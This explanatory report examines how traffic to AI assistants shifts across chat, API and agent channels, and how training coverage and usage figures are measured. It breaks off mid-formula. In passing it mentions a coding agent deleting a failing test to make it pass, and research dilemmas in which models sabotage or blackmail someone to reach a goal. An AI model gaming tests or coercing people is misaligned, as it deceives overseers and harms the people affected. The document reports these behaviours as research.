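# How requests to AI assistants change as they gain tools, autonomy and business uses

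## Requests, channels and training coverage

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on vast amounts of text. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. At first, most people used these models in a chat window. By 2026 the same models also ran inside companies' software, wrote and tested code, and operated other programs for their users. Alignment training, the part of training meant to shape a model's values and conduct rather than its skills, uses a limited set of situations. As people ask for different things, that set may resemble real use less and less.

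A request is anything a person or program asks a model to do, from a one-line question to a job that takes hours. Traffic is all the requests a deployed model receives over a period, and the request distribution is the share of traffic that each kind of request makes up. Requests arrive through a channel, such as consumer chat or the developer API, which other programs use to send requests. Developers measure the text a model receives and produces in tokens, which are often a word or part of one.

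Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A turn is the work the model does from one human message until it next stops, and a session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work.

### One late invoice, four channels

Suppose the owner of a small wholesaler asks a chat assistant how to word a firm reminder about an invoice that is three weeks overdue, without losing the customer. The model has only the details the owner types, such as the amount, the date and perhaps a sentence of history. It gives one answer, which the owner reads and can edit, send or discard. A bad answer wastes a few minutes if the owner notices that it is bad.

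The wholesaler's billing program can handle the same invoice through the API. Every night it puts each late customer's name, amount and due date into a template that a programmer wrote months ago, sends the result to the model and pastes the reply into an email. Nobody writes the individual requests, and possibly nobody reads the replies. Each request is still a single step with little context, but a flaw in the template now reaches every customer on the list. Anthropic, the model's developer, has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It also cannot see whether a person reviews the reply later in an API customer's system, so a reminder that a clerk checks may look the same to Anthropic as one that goes straight out.

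Suppose the program has started demanding payment from customers who have already paid, and the owner's programmer tells a coding agent to fix it. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduces one such agent, Claude Code, which can search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and push the changes to GitHub, a service where programmers store shared code. The programmer may write only one sentence. The agent gathers the rest of the context from files, error messages and test results, sometimes over dozens of tool calls. Tests and the programmer's review catch some mistakes, but if both miss one, the program keeps billing people wrongly. An agent that cannot make a test pass could also simply delete the test, which an assistant limited to chat could not do.

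The last channel is an agent inside the accounts software. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* describes a case similar to the wholesaler's. The owner asks the agent to prepare for payroll on the 15th, using the bookkeeping program QuickBooks and the payment service PayPal, and to draft a reminder for each overdue customer. The agent reads the bank balance, open invoices, bills due and incoming payments, and builds a 30-day cash forecast. The owner uses the forecast to decide whether to chase anyone. The agent then scores each late customer on past payments and drafts a friendly reminder for those who usually pay on time and a firmer one for those who often pay late. Nothing goes out until the owner approves the drafts.

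That check is partly optional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* says that owners approve the plan first or, when they are ready, let the work run end to end. The agent can see only what the employee using it could already see, which limits some of the damage. But a wrong reminder still reaches a customer, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an action that cannot be undone.

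The four requests call for quite different conduct, though a developer who sorted requests by topic would file them all under "invoices". In chat, the assistant should give honest, sensible advice, while an agent working inside the accounts should look only at the records it needs, send only what the owner agreed to, and say so when the books don't match.

### How alignment training works

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving towards a user. OpenAI (2022) described how it turned such a model into ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer.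 In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the assistant's replies, and training made higher-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later practice, which keeps this outline and adds to it. Anthropic first trains the model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The example conversations come next, followed by reinforcement learning in many training environments, which are simulated tasks where the model acts and receives a score. A simple environment might consist of one harmful request from a user, while a richer one adds tools and detailed instructions from the business that deploys the model.

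Developers also use environments to teach skills. An environment that rewards code for passing tests improves a model's programming, but the score may not reflect whether the model was honest about how it got the code to pass. Kutasov and colleagues observe that the mix of skill-focused environments is changing and growing rapidly, and warn against assuming that standard alignment data will keep generalizing as well as it has.

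### Why the match with traffic matters

When a request closely resembles something in the alignment data, the developer has shown the model what to do or scored its attempts. For other requests, the developer relies on generalization, meaning that the model behaves as intended in situations unlike those in training. This is normal, since nobody trained Claude on this particular wholesaler, and a model that behaved well only in situations it was trained on would be of little use. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might go wrong.

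They also hypothesize that when coverage is too thin, the model falls back on habits from pretraining, including what it learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Their evidence comes from fictional dilemmas in which an AI can sabotage or blackmail someone to reach its goal. Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI another name, as if training had attached good conduct to the character called Claude. They attribute the Claude 4 models' failures in such tests mostly to a gap in the alignment data, which was very largely chat.

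A developer could inspect every example in a model's fine-tuning set (the smaller, chosen set of examples used for further training) and still not know how the model will act on a request unlike any of them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The two models generalized to different values.

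Competence is also an unreliable sign that an assistant will behave well. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) changed the form of inputs without changing their meaning and tested eight models on them. Once the models could work with the altered inputs, they often kept much of their skill, but alignment failures rose more sharply than their skill fell. Artificial rewriting differs from a new kind of customer request, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if the pattern holds, the wholesaler's agent could reconcile the books flawlessly and still mishandle a customer's private records.

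### Shift, tail and coverage

Distribution shift is a difference between the requests a model was trained on and those it now receives. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, study a narrower version, which is measurable change in users' prompts after deployment relative to the prompts in the instruction fine-tuning data. They trained small models on real chat prompts from 2023 and 2024 and compared each with a counterpart trained on data matching the test prompts. One model trained only on prompts from the early months lost 53% of comparisons on later prompts and won 30%. Another AI model judged the answers for quality, so the result concerns usefulness rather than values, and the models were far smaller than commercial assistants. The result still shows that ordinary changes in what people ask can make training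 data outdated.

The long tail is the many kinds of request that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of traffic. It is hard to see from outside because, when Anthropic groups tool calls into clusters for publication, its system drops any cluster with too few customers or too few distinct calls.

Training coverage is the share of traffic that closely resembles situations in the alignment training data. If *p(k)* is the share of traffic that belongs to kind *k*, coverage *C* is the sum of *p(k)* over all the kinds that the training data covers, and the uncovered share is *U* = 1 − *C*. The value of *C* depends on how finely one divides traffic into kinds and on how close a resemblance must be to count. If "invoices" is a kind, training data that covers the chat question also covers the accounts agent, but it may not if "invoices, with access to the books and the power to send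 email" is a separate kind.

The mix of requests can shift without reducing training coverage, as when recipe questions double and the training data already covers recipes well. Coverage can also fall without any new kind of request appearing. If 90% of a hypothetical model's traffic is chat, all of it covered, and 10% is agent work, half of it covered, then coverage is 95%. If agent work grows to 40% of traffic and half of it is still covered, coverage drops to 80%.

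### Four reasons why traffic changes

People can move existing work to another channel. The wholesaler who used to ask for a draft of a reminder now has an agent write it from the ledger. Anthropic gives the example of blog posts in a 2026 report from its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. The requests are similar in chat and in Claude Code, but a typical chat takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Training may cover the topic well but not the new way of working.

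New users bring their own habits and needs, and a change of audience can apparently affect requests more than the passing of a year. In the chat data that Seegmiller and Preum used, prompts from different places overlapped much less than prompts from different months. The average similarity score was 0.05 across places and 0.54 across months, where values near 0 mean little overlap. A few heavy users could dominate the sample from one city, so the size of the gap may be overstated.

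Existing users may also ask for more as they learn what a model can do. Anthropic found that over seven months, Claude Code sessions shifted from debugging towards whole jobs such as deploying software or analysing data, and the estimated value of the typical task rose by about a quarter. Users may have grown more ambitious, or the mix of users may have changed, since the figures cover all sessions rather than following the same people over time.

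Finally, new capabilities create requests that nobody made before. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes giving one of OpenAI's personal agents a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. People could always watch their own bills, but they had no reason to ask a chatbot to do it when it did nothing between messages. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) argues more broadly, on OpenAI's behalf, that ideas once held back by time, cost or expertise are becoming practical. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. Of the four mechanisms, this one is also the most awkward for training, because a developer cannot collect examples of requests that users have not yet made.

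The causes are easier to separate in theory than in data. Anthropic says that new users, harder tasks and a better product all affect its measurements at once, and that it can observe only the net result.

### When each channel opened

The first channel was the API, which OpenAI (2020) announced on 11 June 2020 in private beta as a general "text in, text out" interface. The company said it was hard to predict what customers would build, and it reviewed each proposed application before launch, considering factors such as how open-ended the application was and who would use it. OpenAI opened the chat channel to the public on 30 November 2022 with ChatGPT, a free research preview released partly to learn about problems the company did not already know of.

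Anthropic made computer use available to developers on 22 October 2024, allowing a model to operate a browser or desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Anthropic explained that this matters because a model can then work with ordinary software the way people do. It released the coding tool Claude Code as a limited preview on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI launched its own, Codex, that May.

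Coding agents then spread beyond coding. Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that it could read, change and create files on a user's computer. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, noted that Claude Code had always been a general agent, although it looked like a developer tool, because running code and terminal commands covers almost anything one can do on a computer. A channel's name is therefore not a reliable guide to the requests it receives. Claude for Small Business, the package behind the payroll example, came out in May 2026.

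OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, record that an Agents API entered public beta on 10 September. Customers' programs can use it to start agents that use tools and keep a session going across turns, rather than just sending text and receiving text back.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. The agents work through the apps a user has connected and ask before sensitive steps such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100 plan to its $20 plan and to users in Europe, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

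### The question in testable form

Developers add training data for each new channel, so the uncovered share *U* depends on whether traffic outside the training data grows faster than new training can shrink it. Finding out requires samples of traffic from different dates, with the same rule for "closely resembles" applied to each.

The overall rate of misconduct also depends on how well the model behaves on requests its training didn't cover. If *C* and *U* are the covered and uncovered shares of requests, and *m* is the rate of misconduct per request, the overall rate is *C* × *m*(covered) + *U* × *m*(uncovered). When the two rates are about equal, a growing *U* barely changes the overall rate. But if the uncovered rate is ten times the covered one, uncovered requests account for more than half of all misconduct even when they make up only 10% of requests.

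## Choosing whether to count users, conversations, tool calls or tokens

Coverage is a share of traffic, so anyone estimating it must first decide what to count. That choice can change the answer more than tenfold. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with use of ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Of the people on personal plans who used either product, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of their output tokens (the text a model writes rather than reads). On business plans, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output tokens.

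Almost no consumers use Codex, but it writes about a sixth of the text consumers get from Codex and ChatGPT. Codex's share of use therefore depends heavily on whether we count users or text, because its few users get so much more text. The shares imply that a Codex user on a business plan gets about ten times as much text from Codex as the average active user gets from ChatGPT. On personal plans the ratio is at least twenty.

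Product names are also only a rough guide to what counts as agent work. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. About four in ten Codex turns therefore used no external tool, and ChatGPT may well handle more tool-using turns than Codex because it has far more users.

### The average engineer and all engineers together

Johnston and colleagues also broke down the business figures by job, for companies where they had good data on job titles. Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens, but 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

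If person *i* produces *a(i)* tokens with an agent and *t(i)* tokens in total, the average share is the mean of *a(i)*/*t(i)* over all *n* people. The pooled share is the sum of all the *a(i)* divided by the sum of all the *t(i)*. The average weights everyone equally, while the pooled share weights people by how many tokens they produce. An engineer who never opens Codex and produces few tokens counts as much as anyone else in the average but barely affects the pooled share.

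If 26.8% of engineers worked only in Codex and the rest only in ChatGPT, the Codex group would have to produce about 21 times as many tokens per person to reach a pooled share of 88.3%. Real engineers use both, so the true ratio will differ. The 26.8% is the better guide to how far a typical engineer has changed tools, and the 88.3% to how engineers use the output of OpenAI's models overall.

Some figures instead give the share of users who did something at least once. In May 2026, 25.6% of sampled Codex users on personal plans sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. The share of requests that large could be far smaller. The share of users can also rise just because people send more requests. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who sends ten a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one that month, and someone who sends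 thirty has a 26% chance, even though the mix of requests is the same.

### One service counted four ways

A hypothetical service has 1,000 users. In one month, 990 of them chat, using 10,000 tokens each, and ten use an agent, using 200,000 tokens each. Chat uses 9.9 million tokens in total and agent work uses 2 million, so agent users make up 1% of all users and account for about 17% of the tokens. Each user has ten conversations or sessions. The agent makes 50 tool calls per session, and the chat assistant has no tools. In this example, the alignment data covers all of the chat and half of the agent work.

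| Unit | Chat | Agents | Agents' share | Training coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 990 | 10 | 1% | 99.5% |
| Conversations or sessions | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 99.5% |
| Tokens | 9.9 million | 2 million | 17% | 92% |
| Tool calls | 0 | 5,000 | 100% | 50% |

The developer could honestly report coverage of 99.5% or 50%, depending on the unit. Trends also depend on the unit. If the ten agent users double their token use and everyone else's stays the same, the agent users' share of tokens rises to 29% while their share of users stays at 1%.

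### Matching the unit to the question

Users are the right unit for measuring how many people a model's conduct affects, such as how many customers it flattered. But a count of users leaves out people who receive the model's output without using the model themselves. The wholesaler's billing program counts as one API customer, though it sends reminders to everyone who owes the wholesaler money.

Token counts are a reasonable first measure of how much work a model does, but they vary greatly with the type of output. Anthropic (2026), in its June Economic Index report, found that conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Counting tokens therefore gives one app as much weight as fifteen or more explanations. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth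 as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A short answer about a drug dose adds very little to a token count, even if a wrong answer could do great harm.

People can also use tokens just to impress others. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Meta ran an internal competition rewarding token use, and that companies' costs rose without a similar rise in productivity. A drop in token use after such a fad ends would not mean that people had stopped giving agents work.

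Use can also be measured in hours of agent time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Such totals add together the hours of agents running at the same time, which is how OpenAI's heaviest internal Codex users reach about 71 hours in a single day. Hours also fall when a faster model does the same job, so they are unreliable for comparing one year with the next.

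For alignment, it would be most useful to count the situations in which the model must choose well. Counting people's messages misses many of these. In the earlier blog post example, the Claude Code user typically wrote a single prompt, but the agent made decisions throughout. Counting turns or tool calls comes closer, but it gives opening a file the same weight as emailing a customer. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled to be irreversible. It also scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, which comes closer still, but it treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

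Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread. They suggest tracking the difficulty of delegated tasks, running time, reuse of workflows, the number of agents working at once, and what the agents produce. These measures are sensible for economists, but none directly measures how often an agent had to decide whether to do something it shouldn't.

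### How a model sorts traffic

Counting users or tokens requires only logs, but sorting requests by kind requires reading them. Companies usually use a model for this, both to protect privacy and because there is far too much text for people to read.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the company's tool Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, analyzes conversations. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The system tallies multiple-choice answers and groups open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. Researchers receive only the descriptions and totals for groups above a minimum size, and nobody sees the conversations.

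OpenAI's Codex study is similar but uses a fixed list of task types instead of open-ended groups. Its classifier labels each request by the result the user wants, so a request for a sales report counts as a report even if the agent writes code to produce it. Johnston and colleagues published their category descriptions, so outsiders can judge where the boundaries lie.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from different developers. The data consist of token counts and other records, plus category labels that OpenRouter produced with Google's text classifier for about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The researchers never saw the text of the requests.

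### Where the labels go wrong

Small changes in a question's wording can change the results, and Anthropic (2026) concedes that the resulting errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It learned this in a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had skewed the answers.

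A model that must give an answer will give one even when there is nothing to find. In Anthropic's made-up example, when asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude answers that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, since they seem to prefer sitting down. The same happens when a question requires a problem for every conversation and doesn't allow "no problem" as an answer. Anthropic's instructions for naming groups make this worse by slightly favouring descriptions of clearly harmful behaviour. Anyone estimating how often users ask for something harmful should therefore check whether the classifier could answer "nothing notable".

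The error can also make results look more reassuring than they should. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but sometimes judged that a human was involved when none was. The study's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop is therefore probably too high, at least as a measure of what the transcripts show.

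Several of these studies sort requests using O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses Anthropic data in which each request is matched to one of 17,659 of these tasks. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic groups the individual tasks into a hierarchy of its own, while Microsoft and OpenAI match conversations to O\*NET's broader "intermediate work activities". Similar headings in two companies' reports may therefore cover different requests.

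The list of tasks suits office work better than personal use. Anthropic classes about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A classifier that has to pick a task may file a 5 a.m. question about getting back to sleep under a nurse's or counsellor's work, even though the person asking isn't doing a job. Job labels also describe the task, not the person. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things.

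Even for work, labels for narrow task categories are unreliable. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents. To check a model's O\*NET labels, the researchers had 14 people with advanced machine-learning training assign samples to the broadest task categories without seeing the model's choice. These people agreed with the model on 74% of individual tools and 78% of servers, which are bundles of related tools. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.57 for tools and 0.32 for servers. At finer levels, two models agreed less than 70% of the time, so a shift of a few percentage points between two narrow categories could easily be noise.

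**Estimates of human time.** Johnston and colleagues had a small model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. On 1,000 competitive programming problems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That is good enough to tell easy problems from hard ones, but programming contests are much tidier than office work. The estimate is also based only on the request, not on whether Codex completed it. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* described the requests as estimated to "save" more than an hour of human work, which is a stronger claim than the study made.

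OpenRouter's classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. If a coding agent starts every request with the same long instructions, the classifier may never reach the part that differs. Aubakirova and colleagues exclude labels with a confidence below 0.5 and leave the "Others" category out of most of their analyses. Both choices remove requests that don't fit the existing categories, which are the requests most likely to be new.

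### What the samples distort or leave out

A random sample of tool calls over-represents long jobs. If 100 coding jobs use 60 tool calls each and 100 customer-service jobs use three each, coding makes up half the jobs but 95% of the tool calls. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and found that nearly half were for software engineering. It warns that this method over-represents work with many steps, such as repeated file edits. Software's share of the jobs that customers give their agents may be much lower.

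Anthropic cannot reliably join API requests into sessions, so it cannot count jobs, which would be the obvious remedy. This also hides patterns of conduct across requests. For example, looking up a customer, exporting the record and emailing the file can each be harmless, but together they leak private data. Claude Code sessions are complete, but they come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

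The dates sampled also affect the results. Anthropic's earlier Economic Index reports each used a sample of seven days, and its newer system samples every day. On 14 April 2026, just before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Someone comparing a week in April with a week in June could mistake the end of tax season for a lasting fall in requests about tax.

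Some traffic also never enters the sample. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and its Claude Code data came only from consumers who let the company train on their data. OpenAI estimated task times for 0.1% of personal accounts, also limited to those that allow training. OpenRouter labels requests only from users who agree to share data in return for a discount. People who refuse to share data may well make more sensitive requests, and businesses often make different ones.

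For alignment, the worst omission is probably unattended work. OpenAI's figures for running time exclude turns that start from a batch script, and Anthropic restricted its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to interactive ones. Studies like these would leave out the wholesaler's nightly billing job, even though a person is less likely to see a mistake there before it reaches a customer.

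Anthropic plans to raise its privacy threshold, the minimum number of users a group must have before it appears in the results. A rare kind of request could then disappear from the published figures even if people make it just as often.

### A checklist for usage figures

These questions apply to any usage figure. The answers are for the 16.5% of output tokens that Codex produced on personal plans.

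| Question | Answer for the 16.5% |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers count? | Output tokens, without the files and messages that Codex read. |
| What is it a share of? | The output of ChatGPT and Codex on personal plans. API traffic, business plans and other companies' products fall outside it. |
| Did they pool everyone's use or average each person's share? | They pooled it, so heavy users dominate. |
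| Which dates does it cover? | The 28 days to 11 June 2026, before OpenAI launched its Dots agents. |
| What assigned the labels, and did anyone check them? | The logs show which product wrote the text, so no model had to guess. But some Codex turns are plain chat, and some ChatGPT turns use tools. |
| Could it change while people's requests stayed the same? | Yes. A Codex model that wrote longer answers would raise it. |
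| Does the unit suit the question? | It suits a question about the volume of output. It gives no count of the situations in which Codex had to choose well. |

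## Comparing consumer chat with developer API traffic

Anthropic's Economic Index is the best starting point for comparing consumer chat with API traffic because it samples both and classifies them in the same way. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025), the first edition to cover both, analyzes a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, and a million records from its API, all from August 2025.

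The two samples are not fully comparable. The conversations came from Free and Pro accounts over about a week and exclude any that Anthropic had flagged as possible safety violations, so they probably understate how often people ask for something harmful. The API records came from customers who accounted for about half of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, which by Anthropic's definition excludes companies that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Each record is one prompt and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so the sample may contain only part of a long job.

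### What people ask in chat

Coding was the most common use even in consumer chat. About 36% of the August conversations matched tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, mostly programming. Education followed with 12%, then office work and the arts (including copyediting and fiction) with about 8% each. By November, education had reached 15% and computing had fallen to 34% from a peak of 40% in March, according to the Index's January edition (Anthropic, 2026).

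Anthropic also labels each conversation as work, coursework or personal use, because job categories don't show why people ask. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. That leaves work at about 46% in both months.

The February sample came from a single, unusual week. Coursework's share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break, and by five where term was in session. The week also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Typical requests from newer users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party.

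Claude.ai is also an unusual chat service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4.2% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts concerned programming. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. A developer who took Claude.ai as typical of chat would expect far too much code and too little everyday advice.

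### What programs send through the API

Computing tasks made up 44% of API records in August 2025, and office work made up another 10%. Education, which is prominent in chat, accounted for less than 4%. Resolving technical problems in software and debugging web pages each made up about 6% of records, and building or testing AI systems made up another 5%.

Some of the smaller uses matter more for alignment than their share suggests because they affect people who never chose to use Claude. These include processing business and recruitment data, which made up about 2% of records, and automated support for payment and billing problems, which was also common. By November, office work had grown to 13% of API records, which Anthropic takes as a sign that businesses were automating email, document processing and scheduling.

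API customers also supply more material when they want a longer result. Across tasks, Appel and colleagues found that a 1% longer input was associated with a 0.38% longer output, so doubling the input was associated with about 30% more output. They concluded that businesses may struggle to use Claude for complex work when the necessary information is scattered or exists only in employees' heads. Long inputs also create an alignment problem because they may include customers' emails or other people's files. The model has to treat any instructions in that text as material to work on rather than as orders from its user.

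Price seems to have had less influence on what businesses asked for. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 10% less were used only about 3% more. Appel and colleagues think a model's capabilities and the value of automating a task matter more. If so, a more capable model could change the mix of API requests more than a price cut would.

### Code and roleplay on OpenRouter

For API traffic beyond Claude, Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming grew from roughly 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November. The starting figure is less reliable because consistent category labels began only in May. They say their category findings describe mid-2025, not the whole preceding year.

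Programming's share of requests was probably much lower than its share of tokens. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so programming could produce half the tokens with only 20% to 25% of requests. A rise in its token share can therefore come from longer prompts as well as from more of them.

The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, while the average reply grew from about 150 to 400. One of the study's charts shows prompts growing since early 2024. Programming was the main cause of the longer prompts. Requests to understand, debug or write code routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly short.

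The other large category was roleplay, which made up about 52% of the tokens handled by open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models handled around a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so their roleplay alone made up roughly 17% of all tokens on the service. Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as roleplaying games, and about 15% were labeled as adult content.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because content filters constrain those models less. But closed models still handled 42% of roleplay tokens in the study's last weeks, down from about 70% in May, so the developers of closed models can't ignore roleplay. Roleplay complicates alignment because the user asks the model to speak as someone whose values may differ from its own. The user may also give the model a new name, which made Claude behave worse in Kutasov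 and colleagues' fictional dilemmas.

### How much work people hand over

Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion, or hands it over and then only gives feedback on the result. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user asks for an explanation, works through drafts with Claude, or asks Claude to check the user's own work. A few conversations fit neither category.

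| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% automation, 56% augmentation | Not sampled |
| August 2025 | 49% automation, 47% augmentation | 77% automation, 12% augmentation |
| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation | Automation still dominant |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Automation sharply lower, augmentation slightly higher |

In August, automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of the API's task categories, compared with 47% of Claude.ai's. This suggests that businesses choosing tasks that are easy to hand over explains only part of the gap.

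The rise and fall of automation on Claude.ai came mainly from conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth. Their share rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, and concludes that the August figure overstated the speed of the trend.

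A change of classifier also explains part of the August peak. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the previous edition's model, they got 45% automation instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the drop from August to November, so we can learn little from a change of a few points between editions unless the classifier stayed the same.

The automation label also covers very different amounts of human oversight. Someone who pastes a letter into Claude.ai and types "translate this" counts as automating, even if they then read every line. So does a program that translates the letter and sends it straight to a customer. The two channels could therefore differ more in oversight than their automation rates, 77% and 49%, suggest.

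### Why API automation fell in February 2026

In Anthropic's figures, API automation fell sharply while augmentation rose only slightly. Automation, augmentation and everything else must add up to 100%, so most of the lost share must have gone to records that fit neither label. The fall is therefore unlikely to mean that businesses had gone back to working through tasks with Claude, because augmentation would then have risen by about as much as automation fell.

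A change in the sample's makeup fits the figures better. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many small API calls, each of which Anthropic's system labels as a separate task. If a programmer tells Claude Code to fix the wholesaler's billing bug, a record from the middle of that job might contain only a failed test and Claude's next edit. Nobody in that record hands over a task or discusses a draft, so a classifier could reasonably choose neither label.

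The effect could be large. In a hypothetical sample, 77% of ordinary API records count as automation but only 30% of Claude Code fragments do. If fragments grew from 10% to 40% of the sample, measured automation would fall from 72% to 58%, even if no customer changed how much work it handed over.

PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, attributes the fall in API automation to a change in how workflows are classified. In the main text of its March edition, Anthropic uses the splitting of Claude Code jobs to explain a different result, the flat concentration of API tasks, so the link to automation is an inference. Even so, the fall is much more likely to reflect changes in labelling and in the sample than users delegating less. The automation rate for API traffic without Claude Code would settle the question, and Anthropic's June edition does show Claude Code separately in some of its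 results.

The fall could mislead a developer into thinking that people were supervising API work more closely, at a time when coding agents were adding much of the traffic.

### Coding leaves Claude.ai

Anthropic says coding is migrating from Claude.ai to the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. These appear to be relative changes, not percentage points.

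The published chat shares show only a small part of that fall, from 36% in August to 35% in February, but Anthropic switched from the 2010 to the 2019 version of the occupation codes in between. If the 18% fall was calculated with the newer codes for both dates, coding made up about 43% of Claude.ai conversations in August.

Even if coding's share really fell, programmers may not have left. If the number of coding conversations stayed the same while other conversations grew by 40%, coding's share would drop from 43% to 35%. February's new users, who asked for things like haikus and sports scores, probably caused some of the change. The growth of Claude Code makes it plausible that coding work moved too, but Anthropic compares separate samples and doesn't follow individual programmers between channels.

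### Sales emails and automated trading

To find new patterns in API use, Anthropic looked for tasks that appeared at least 300 times in the February data and had at least doubled since November. Sales outreach and automated trading stood out. The sales tasks included researching possible business customers, adding details to customer records and drafting cold emails. The trading tasks included monitoring markets, proposing specific investments and keeping traders informed.

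A task can pass Anthropic's test and still be very rare, since 300 appearances in a sample of a million records come to just 0.03%. Anthropic also samples records rather than customers, so one large customer launching one product might account for much of a doubling.

Still, both kinds of work call for conduct that a typical chat doesn't. Claude should be honest with the recipient of a cold email, even though that person isn't its user, never asked for the email and may not know a model wrote it. Adding details to customer records can mean collecting information that customers never gave the company. A trading program, like the wholesaler's billing program, can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices.

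### Calculating the distance between chat and the API

Total variation distance measures how far apart two request distributions are. If *c(k)* is the share of chat traffic in category *k*, and *a(k)* is the share of API traffic in the same category, the distance is

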